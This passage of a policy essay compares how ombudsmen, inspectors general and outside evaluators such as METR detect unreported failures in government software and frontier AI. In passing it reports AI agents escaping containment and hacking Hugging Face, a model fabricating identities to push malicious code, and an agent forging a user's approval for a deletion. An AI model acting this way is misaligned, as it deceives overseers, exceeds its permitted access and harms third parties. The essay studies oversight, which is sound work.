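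California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A hack that injures nobody and does less than catastrophic damage can qualify only under the law's fourth category. That category requires a model to deceive its own developer, so breaking into another company's computers is not enough.

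Constantin also mentions that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the hack. During that time, the company either had not noticed or had noticed and not told the public. The law would probably not have required a report in either case, so officials could not tell from the lack of one which had happened.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. It proposed extending the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, meaning those in which a model could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

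That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but perhaps not OpenAI's next disclosed incident. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the pause and changes such as running frontier training without live internet access. A model that goes online without attacking anybody has not compromised another organisation's information, although its developer has lost some control over what it can reach.

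The public learned from both disclosures about failures it might otherwise not have heard of. The disclosures don't show what share of such incidents OpenAI or any other developer discloses, because nobody outside the companies has a full list to compare them with. They also don't show that OpenAI was the first to detect the failures, since the victim of a hack may notice it first.

### What a legal duty can change

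A duty to report has the least effect on failures that nobody notices. It can even discourage a company from looking for them, because a deadline that runs from discovery never starts if the company does not discover the incident. A duty to monitor, like the one OpenAI proposed, addresses this more directly but may still not be enough. Hospitals already had to track medical errors and harm to take part in Medicare, and they missed about half of the events.

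One reason may be that few people checked how well the hospitals tracked harm. In the 2012 study, hospital accreditors said they focused on how a hospital used information about events rather than how it collected it, and that they would examine the reporting system only if they came across evidence of a problem. In 2025 the inspector general recommended that CMS ensure that its inspectors prioritised the tracking requirement. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* lists the recommendation as closed without implementation.

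Lawmakers have more influence over classification because they write the definitions. A list of specific events leaves staff less to decide than a general term such as "harm" does. The inspector general has repeatedly asked health agencies for common definitions. The reporting system that veterans' hospitals use, for instance, had no category for AI. But the definition also has to include the right events. Because SB 53 left out hacks like the one on Hugging Face, developers had no duty to report them.

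SB 53's fourth category could be especially hard to apply. Staff who catch a model evading its monitoring have to decide whether it was deceiving them and whether its behaviour demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Two careful companies could judge the same behaviour differently. If lawmakers required a report of every successful escape from a test environment, whatever the model's apparent motive, companies would have less to decide, but regulators would receive more reports of minor events.

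A legal duty to report can also discourage organisations from withholding failures, but only if they might be caught. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million per violation in California and, in New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a company thought it had a 5% chance of being caught hiding an incident in California, the expected fine would be at most $50,000. Large developers under these laws each have annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine alone would hardly deter them, though damage to their reputation might cost them far more.

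SB 53 makes discovery more likely by protecting certain employees who report dangers or violations. Its requirement to publish safety documents also lets outsiders notice some omissions. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could not have noticed a missing incident report, because those reports are confidential.

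The hospital figures are weak evidence that legal duties increase reporting. Of the events their own systems captured, hospitals reported five of the 15 that they were legally required to report (33%) and seven of the 79 that they were not required to report (9%). The comparison is rough, because the events covered by the rules were often more serious and hospitals might have reported more of them anyway. The 9% also leaves out voluntary reports to patient safety organisations, which the law keeps confidential. Even with a legal duty, hospitals failed to report two-thirds of the captured events that the law covered.

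## Powers, staff and independence

The inspector general could measure what hospitals left out because it had the right to obtain patients' records and had nurses and doctors who could interpret them. An office without either would have had to rely on the hospitals' own figures. The law on what an office may examine varies between countries.

| Office | Can it start without a complaint? | How does it get evidence? | What can it do about a failure? |
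|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Ombudsman (Australia) | Yes | Can issue formal notices demanding information | Recommend |
| Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (UK) | No | Can compel documents and witnesses | Recommend |
| National Ombudsman (Netherlands) | Yes | Agencies must supply information | Recommend |
| US inspectors general | Yes | Direct access to their department's records, and subpoenas | Recommend |
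| GAO (US) | Yes | Can sue an agency that withholds records | Recommend |
| EU data protection authorities | Yes | Can demand information and inspect premises | Order changes, ban a use of data, fine |

Data protection authorities are regulators that enforce privacy law. They can stop a system, but only on grounds that concern personal data.

### Starting without a complaint

The main public-service ombudsmen in England need a complaint before they can investigate. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman covers UK government departments and the health service in England, and complaints about departments have to come through a member of Parliament. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman covers councils. Once it has a complaint, it can extend the investigation to other people it finds the council has wronged. Northern Ireland's ombudsman has been able to open investigations without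 a complaint since 2018, and the Welsh ombudsman since 2019.

This power would have made little difference to Robodebt, because people had complained about averaging before the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened its own-initiative investigation. The power matters more for a failure like the uncharged US tax penalties. If software at the British tax authority made the same mistake, the ombudsman would have no complaint to investigate, but the National Audit Office, the UK's public auditor, could still find the mistake.

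An office may also have the power and seldom use it, as Australia's Merit Protection Commissioner has so far.

### Documents, code and logs

A reviewer may need a program's code to see the rule it follows, its logs to see what it did in each case, and the law to compare them with. The software that unlawfully cancelled Australian benefits followed its written instructions exactly, so checking the code against them would have revealed nothing wrong. In US veterans' hospitals, patient records didn't show which notes AI had helped to write, so even a reviewer with full access to the records couldn't have learned this from them.

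Contractors often hold the information about how automated systems work. In *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2025), Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, described two Australian cases in which people sought this information under freedom of information laws. One asked about a behavioural interview program, and the other about a program that calculated rent subsidies. Both requests failed because the agency did not "hold" the explanation. The supplier held it, but the law did not apply to the supplier.

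Those laws give rights to the public, but a review body may have stronger ones. An inspector general can subpoena a contractor directly, but an ombudsman whose powers cover only the agency could meet the same obstacle. Anderson argued that if agencies don't publish their systems' rules and algorithms, someone independent must be able to examine them. He wanted the government to decide on the role of outside oversight bodies while it was designing its new rules on automated decisions.

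Even full legal access depends on honest answers, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman did not always get about Robodebt.

### Knowing which systems exist

An executive order of December 2020 required US federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. Auditors could use these lists to choose which systems to examine. The New South Wales Ombudsman had to commission a voluntary survey to get similar information.

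GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined the list of AI uses kept by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax service. Two members of the House of Representatives had asked for the review. In June 2025 the list contained 126 active uses, up from 10 in 2022. Seventy-seven were still in development. Those in operation included chatbots for taxpayers and models that help choose which tax returns to audit.

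The public could see less than half of the list, because agencies may withhold sensitive uses and some research, and the IRS had marked 65 of the 126 uses as one or the other. GAO had access to the full internal version and found tools missing from it. IRS criminal investigators used several contractor-supplied AI tools to gather online information for building cases, and had listed none of them. They planned to add seven uses. The IRS had also left out AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, including by biometric methods. Officials responsible for that contract said they had not known ID.me was using AI.

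GAO found these omissions by reading documents and interviewing officials, so it could not say how many others there were. Procurement officials had run some keyword searches but had not reviewed all the service's existing contracts for AI, and one said thousands of documents remained unexamined. Keyword searches can miss uses of AI because contracts tend to describe the result the government wants to buy and may never mention AI. The service had contract software with an AI search function that might have helped, but in May 2025 its procurement staff had no plans to review the existing contracts.

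The AI uses that the IRS did list were often added late. Forty-three had begun before August 2022, when the IRS first published an inventory, but did not appear in its internal inventory until 2023 or later. Work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats among people using IRS systems began in November 2022, but the tool was not added until June 2025. Changes in the federal definition of what to include caused some of the delay. For example, agencies had to list every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024.

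GAO also found at least one quality problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked basic information such as whether the system was running. One entry described a model the IRS built to help select tax returns for research audits. Two other units later started using it to choose taxpayers to audit for suspected non-compliance. The IRS thought one entry was enough because the purposes were similar. GAO disagreed, since a model that works for one group of taxpayers can carry different risks when another unit applies it to a different group. An auditor looking for risky systems could easily overlook the two later uses.

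The Department of Agriculture had a similar problem. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, published in May 2026, found that nobody could verify the department's list of 82 operational AI uses, because it relied entirely on annual reports from the people responsible for each use. Seventy-three of the 82 had gone into operation without the security approval that the department's rules require. The inspectors also picked eight uses that looked likely to have serious effects on people, and asked for evidence that the department had assessed whether they were "high-impact", the federal label that brings extra safeguards. The department had not carried out or documented those assessments as required.

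Neither review tested whether the systems made correct decisions. They found gaps in the records that a later reviewer would need, but didn't identify any taxpayer or farmer whom AI had harmed. The missing entries still seriously hinder random-sample audits, because auditors can't sample the decisions of a system they don't know about.

### People who understand the software

The IRS lost many of the people who could have explained its systems to an auditor. Its research and analytics office told GAO that 63 employees who worked on AI, full-time or as part of their job, left or went on long-term leave between January and May 2025. The IRS later rehired some dismissed staff but moved many to other work. The team that maintained the inventory lost more than three-quarters of its staff and stopped checking entries for quality. In March 2025 the IRS suspended its central reviews of AI uses in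 response to changing federal guidance. A policy issued in February 2026 brought back expert review for high-impact uses.

The procurement office lost over 40% of its staff between May and June 2025. About 80% of the AI uses involved a contractor, and officials said knowledge of existing contracts had already been lost. The remaining staff struggled to answer some questions when the Treasury and the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting unit, asked them to justify individual contracts. An outside auditor would probably have had the same trouble.

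Officials also warned that fewer enforcement staff would mean fewer tax audits, and so less data on their results. The IRS uses this data to train its models, and it can also be used to check whether a model picks the right taxpayers. The cuts may therefore make errors both more likely and harder to detect.

Review bodies also need their own technical staff, or money to hire them. The NSW Ombudsman could pay barristers to settle a legal question, but a question about how a model behaves needs someone who can test the model. The Commonwealth Ombudsman relied on a review by Deloitte, which the department under investigation had hired.

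The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, which include working out what AI skills it lacks and identifying all its existing contracts that involve AI. GAO lists all eight as open and expected a progress letter in the autumn of 2026. The IRS was under a hiring freeze during the review, so it could not recruit more skilled staff even if it agreed that it needed them.

### The dismissal of US inspectors general

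On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, by the count of the news outlet Government Executive (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, each received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings.

The Inspector General Act lets a president remove an inspector general, but the president must notify Congress at least 30 days in advance and give a substantive reason specific to that person. Eight of the dismissed officials sued in February, arguing that Trump had done neither. They included the inspector general for health, whose office had measured wrongful refusals in Medicare Advantage.

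Judge Ana Reyes refused to reinstate them that September. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reports that she wrote that Trump had violated the Act, but that losing 30 days in the job was not the kind of irreparable harm that justifies reinstatement. If she had reinstated them, the president could have given Congress notice and lawfully removed them a month later. She put off deciding whether they were entitled to another remedy, such as back pay, until the Supreme Court had decided a related case.

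The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that in that decision, on 29 June 2026, the court ruled by six votes to three that Congress cannot stop a president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The ruling does not directly settle the inspectors' case, because the law at issue limited the grounds for removal, while the Inspector General Act requires only notice and an explanation. But it probably helps the government, because it rests on a very broad reading of the president's control over executive officials.

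In July 2026 Judge Reyes told both sides to prepare for motions for summary judgment, which would let her decide the case without a trial. The inspectors could still win money or a declaration that their removal was unlawful, but neither would stop a president willing to wait 30 days from removing a current inspector general.

Many of the posts stayed empty. In *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, the advocacy group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) counted 29 vacancies among 72 inspector general posts at the end of 2025, or 40%. In September 2017, GAO found vacancies in 12 of 64 offices, or 19%. The two counts cover slightly different sets of offices. The Justice Department's post was vacant on 1 June 2026 (DOJ OIG, 2026), and the post at the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, was vacant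 in July (GSA OIG, 2026).

Some of the vacancies began well before Trump returned to office in 2025. *Inspectors General Vacancies*, a list on the inspectors general's shared website, showed 36 empty posts in about August 2025. The Treasury's had been vacant for more than six years. The separate office that audits the tax service and found the uncharged penalties had lacked a permanent head for 596 days.

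An inspector general's office keeps its auditors when its head leaves, and some offices have continued to criticise their departments. CREW questioned the independence of two new inspectors general, Cheryl Mason at veterans affairs and John Walk at agriculture, because both had been senior advisers to the head of the department they now oversee. Mason took over in 2025, before her office opened its review of AI chat tools in veterans' hospitals. The Senate confirmed Walk that December, and his office published its report on the agriculture department's AI list five months later. Both reports criticised how the departments managed their AI, although neither covered a politically sensitive programme.

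*Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission* (Broadwater, 2026) reports that some other new appointees have overtly political backgrounds and have investigated alleged fraud in the states instead of the federal agencies they are supposed to scrutinise. Government Executive found that by May 2026 the president's latest nominees generally had experience in an inspector general's office.

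Dismissals may also affect people who keep their jobs. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a think tank, cites reports that the administration removed the housing finance agency's acting inspector general in November 2025 in retaliation for trying to provide information. An auditor who hears of such a case might decide against an inquiry that would embarrass the department's head. Nobody can count the inquiries that offices chose not to open, so published reports can't show how much the removals have changed.

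The administration also withheld funding from the council that supports inspectors general, and later released a fraction of it. The council hosts dozens of inspector general websites and hotlines, according to CREW, so a funding shortfall could close one of the routes employees use to report failures.

### An early warning in the Netherlands

The Dutch National Ombudsman had the powers to start investigations and demand information, and used them three years before the country's childcare benefits scandal brought down the government. In 2014 the tax service, which also paid childcare benefits, stopped payments to more than 200 families because it suspected their childminding agency of fraud. The families complained. In August 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the service had treated them unfairly. It had stopped the money without first establishing whether each family had done anything wrong,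 demanded evidence without making clear what was missing, and taken far too long to deal with objections. The Ombudsman recommended that the service apologise to the families and compensate them.

The families did not get compensation for more than two years. In March 2017, an in-house lawyer at the tax service had also advised that the service had acted wrongly and should compensate them, but her memo did not become public until 2020.

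The Ombudsman was right about those families, but the problem was much larger. The service had demanded full repayment from tens of thousands of parents, often over small mistakes or missing paperwork. The 2017 report did not examine the service's use of nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the service had used nationality unlawfully, including as an indicator in a system that automatically marked some benefit applications as risky. Investigators had picked out the families in the Ombudsman's report through their childminding agency, so their cases gave little indication that such a system existed. Much of the scandal came from harsh rules and human decisions, so a reviewer who examined only the software would have missed most of it.

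Political pressure brought about the change. From 2018, journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published their findings, and two members of parliament kept pressing ministers for documents. In November 2019 a government advisory committee concluded that the tax service had been institutionally biased against the families, and compensation followed. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The data protection authority fined the tax service €2.75 million in 2021.

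If the Ombudsman had been able to order compensation, it could have helped the first families in 2017. To help the other families, it would also have had to ask whether the service was treating them the same way. By then it had a documented pattern and the legal right to widen its inquiry.

### A statistical finding in Sweden

From 2013, Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a machine learning model to score people who claimed a benefit for parents at home with a sick child. Claimants with high scores faced investigation for possible fraud. A person under investigation might know that an official was checking the claim, but could not tell whether the model selected people like them more often than others.

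The Social Insurance Inspectorate, a separate government body that reviews the agency's work, could make that comparison. It obtained data on people the model had selected for checks in 2017 and on others the agency had picked at random. In 2018 it concluded that the profiling, as then designed, did not meet the requirement of equal treatment. Standing review bodies ought to be able to find unreported system faults of this kind, and the inspectorate found this one without an individual complaint that identified it.

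The agency rejected the analysis as flawed and kept using the model. The inspectorate could publish its conclusion and recommend changes, but could not force the agency to stop using the model. Its review covered only one benefit, so it could not establish how profiling affected people who claimed other benefits.

Six years later, in November 2024, the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* and the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports took up the case. The agency had refused to tell them much about how its models worked, so they ran several fairness tests on the inspectorate's data. They reported that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without degrees. Amnesty International called on the agency to stop using the system.

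The journalists made an existing finding much harder to ignore by naming the groups affected and publishing the result where those people might read it. They could do so only because the inspectorate had collected and kept the data, which is a reason to value its review even though the agency dismissed it. Even then, only a minister, a court or a regulator such as the data protection authority could have forced the agency to stop.

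### Article 77 of the EU AI Act

Article 77 of the EU's AI Act gives a new right to information to public authorities that supervise or enforce EU rules protecting fundamental rights. These include equality bodies, data protection authorities and, in some countries, ombudsmen. They may request any documentation that the Act requires for a high-risk system in areas such as hiring, policing or public benefits, in a language and format they can use. If they can't tell from the documents whether someone has broken the rules on fundamental rights, they can ask the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, to organise a technical test of the system.

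The test could be more useful than the documents to a small office, because it would give the office access to technical skills it can't afford. The right to documents also covers companies that make the software, so an authority would be less likely to be told that the agency doesn't have the explanation. But each body can use Article 77 only within its existing jurisdiction and only where it needs the documents for its existing work. If national law requires an ombudsman to have a complaint before acting, the ombudsman will still need one, and its recommendations will have no more force than before.

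Member states had to name the authorities by November 2024, and the article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But most of the documents it covers exist only because of the duties on high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those duties, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits. Until the duties apply, an authority may have the right to demand documents that nobody has been required to write. The wait could be longer for public authorities' existing high-risk systems, which have until August 2030 to comply under the Act as adopted in 2024, unless a significant design change brings them under the rules sooner. The Commission also proposed that rights bodies get documents through the market surveillance authority instead of directly from companies, which would give them a single point of contact but make them dependent on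 another office.

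## Outside reviewers at AI developers

Ombudsmen and inspectors general mostly oversee government, so they cannot examine most of what happens at a developer of advanced AI. The outsiders who do see it are mainly evaluators the companies have let in. The best-documented case is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models.

In November 2026 METR published two reports on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. This acceleration matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find dangerous behaviour in one model before the company uses it to build the next. It is not a system fault, and it has not wronged anyone who could complain.

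### Two versions of a risk report

Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also received a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) puts the central estimate in that version at a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

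The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a twofold speedup. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), meeting it requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that automation plausibly be the cause. The public statement was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, but nobody could measure the figure precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.03.

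METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic itself made the estimate in the private report, so METR was not the first detector. METR found a difference between the private and public versions, which nobody with only the public one could have noticed. It published its review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July, which was quick compared with the Medicare Advantage audit. But if Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier pace, it made as much progress in those sixteen weeks as it previously would have in about seven months.

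METR had found more basic problems in the previous report, from February 2026. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of its staff, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one in its summary of the survey. The survey was also small, offered only coarse answers, and relied on a kind of judgement that METR had earlier found people make poorly. METR accepted the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

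### How METR measured the acceleration

METR based its second November report on an investigation inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They also received forecasts of how a future model would perform, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance, and Anthropic could refuse any request.

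The part of the argument that METR could publish in detail relies on an index that combines results from many standard tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It could include models that Anthropic had never released by dating each one from the day most employees got access to it.

Including the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz writes that it also makes it hard to argue that the pace stayed the same apart from a single jump from one model, Claude Mythos, as someone could with only the released models.

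| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the tests are, which is why the second row is wider. The 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier progress was better than its scores suggested, which would make the later acceleration look too large. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than its competitors do. Most of the METR team settled on a factor of about two.

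METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. In informal polls on the company's internal chat, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave these polls little weight. An engineer who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the computers to run it, and the experiment may fail. A company that reported only the 12-fold speedup would have given a very misleading picture of its overall pace.

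All these figures concern well-specified tasks with answers that someone can grade, and progress on less tidy work could be slower.

### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a notice at the top of the report, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that material had been redacted and describe in general terms what was missing. The missing material included estimates of how quickly Anthropic's training methods were improving.

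*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most worrying finding in the assessment, and it is among the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

The company said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. The reason for the redactions is serious, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could increase the danger that METR was there to assess. It is also commercially convenient, and an outsider can't tell how much of the redacted material would have helped a competitor.

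Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also cancelled part of the review midway, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. In that part, METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic publishes its own figures on how it allocates computing power, but the public has only the company's word for them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans for outside evaluators to monitor such measures.

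Anthropic has since changed its position on the threshold. In the week of METR's assessment, the company wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on its observations of current models. METR's work may have contributed to the change, but the company already had the underlying data.

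METR has also worked at other developers. In October 2026 it reported gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and OpenAI widened that coverage.

### Compared with a public office

METR and an inspector general can both read documents that the public can't see, but the organisation under review can refuse METR access and generally can't refuse an inspector general. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation fall between the two, because they are government bodies but test advanced models by agreement with the developers. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, comes closest to an inspector general.

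| | US inspector general | METR at Anthropic | UK and US institutes | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a review happens | Usually the inspector general | METR and Anthropic together | The institute and the developer together | The Commission |
| What the reviewer can demand | The department's records; others' by subpoena | Nothing | Nothing | Documents, information and access to models |
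| Who controls publication | The inspector general | METR, but Anthropic can redact | The institute, within agreed terms | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
| How long access lasts | Permanently | As long as Anthropic allows | As long as the agreement lasts | As long as the Act covers the model |
| Who pays | The public | Donors; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | The public | The public |

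The terms of METR's reviews have changed quickly. Anthropic could veto publication of an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It used neither that veto nor its right to redact, but the reviewers saw only the company's internal risk report. In November, METR had far more access but could publish less of what it saw. Deeper access may make heavy redaction more likely, because the reviewers learn more that a competitor would want to know.

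Public offices also see secret material, as GAO did with the US tax service's list of AI uses. But Congress can ask GAO for more, while no legislature has a similar right to see what METR saw. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let Congress see the evidence without making it public.

A reviewer's inability to demand information matters most if the company wants to mislead the reviewer. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had legal powers when it investigated Robodebt, and a senior official still misled it. METR has no such powers. There is no sign that Anthropic deceived METR, and by Brinsa's account METR got more access than it expected. A less willing company could invite no reviewers, and then none could report what the company had refused to show.

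### What governments can do

The UK institute is not a regulator, but it has skilled staff and public money, and its testing can expose important behaviour. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed that during one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

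The US center is part of the Commerce Department and has no power of its own to enter a company or take its records. The department can restrict a model through export controls, but these do not by themselves reveal a failure that the developer has kept quiet about.

The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. Under the AI Act as adopted, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to determine whether a company is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluation can include access to source code. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever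 is higher.

These powers might not have helped with the question METR examined. The Act covers models that companies place on the EU market. Its introductory text excludes a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Unreleased models were an important part of METR's evidence, and how far the AI Office could demand data on them is debatable. The Office might reach some of these models by supervising a released model that they helped to build.

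Governments also depend on some of the same outside reviewers as the companies. METR partners with the UK institute and gives technical assistance to the EU AI Office.

### Proposals for permanent reviewers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the arrangement without waiting for its competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the access had begun, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace.

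The comparison with banks leaves out the supervisors' authority, since a bank can't send its supervisor away. Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke.

Gyges also points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. During the November assessment, a member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

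Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it. It also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, so it does not rely on one group's judgement, but it chose all three itself. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can spot a weak or overly friendly review. She works at METR, though she wrote in a personal capacity, and she thought METR had come close to this standard in its investigation of the Hugging Face hack. The Anthropic assessment, six weeks after her article, fell well short of it.

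Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a wider system of independent audits of developers' safety and security claims. The audits would range from short reviews of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Neither California nor New York requires such audits.

Cotra doubts that auditing should come first. An auditor needs a definite claim and an agreed standard to check it against, and she thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to audit. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish what they find. The August risk report partly supports her, since an auditor who checked only whether "not yet by a factor of 2" was true might have approved it.

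*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recommends a permanent team inside each company that checks its risk management and reports to the board instead of to senior managers. Such a team could see commercial secrets without creating a new risk of leaks, and staff could bring concerns to it. It would resemble an inspector general but would have no duty to report to a legislature, so if the board did nothing about a finding, the public might never learn of it.

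The risk of leaks is a real objection to outside reviewers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May others tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and it increased its spending on security. When reviewers work on the company's own equipment, as at Anthropic, there are fewer places from which someone could steal the data.

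Nuclear power offers a model in which outside reviewers have more authority. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed its own inspectors at power plants, which they can enter without the operator's invitation. It has traditionally moved them to another site after a few years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Most of its budget comes from fees it charges the industry, and an operator can't stop paying because it dislikes a report. This funding resolves part of the objection about cost without letting the company choose or dismiss its reviewer.

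Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, drew on nuclear safety and other regulated industries to ask who should audit advanced AI. They recommended that public bodies, not only private auditors, take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, with extensive access to models and facilities. They thought this could require hundreds of employees in the EU or the US.

METR's assessment took about 28 person-weeks of work, a small expense for a company of Anthropic's size. But it covered only one question at one developer, and METR did not check the computing figures. A permanent inspectorate would need many more people with the same skills, and AI companies are trying to hire them too.

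## How a standing body could check advanced AI systems

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a file system or a web browser, can break a rule without anybody knowing about the harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the testing and behaviour of its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, describes a case from the company's internal use. The model needed a user's explicit approval for a deletion, and it supplied a quotation that the user had never written. The user might have been pleased with the finished work, and anyone who noticed the deletion could have blamed a colleague. Anthropic found the case through monitoring software.

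People who lose a benefit know they have lost it. In the earlier worked example, half of those who received a wrong decision noticed a loss. When an AI agent breaks its instructions or its developer's rules (called "misconduct" here, whatever the cause), the share of affected people who notice can be zero.

A standing review body would have to look for unreported failures itself. With an inspector general's powers over AI developers, it could list a developer's systems, secure their records, re-examine a sample, test the channels for reporting problems, check the rules behind the developer's own tests, compare public statements with internal documents, and publish the results. Public offices have used most of these methods on human decisions or ordinary software, but some work less well on AI agents.

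### Listing the systems

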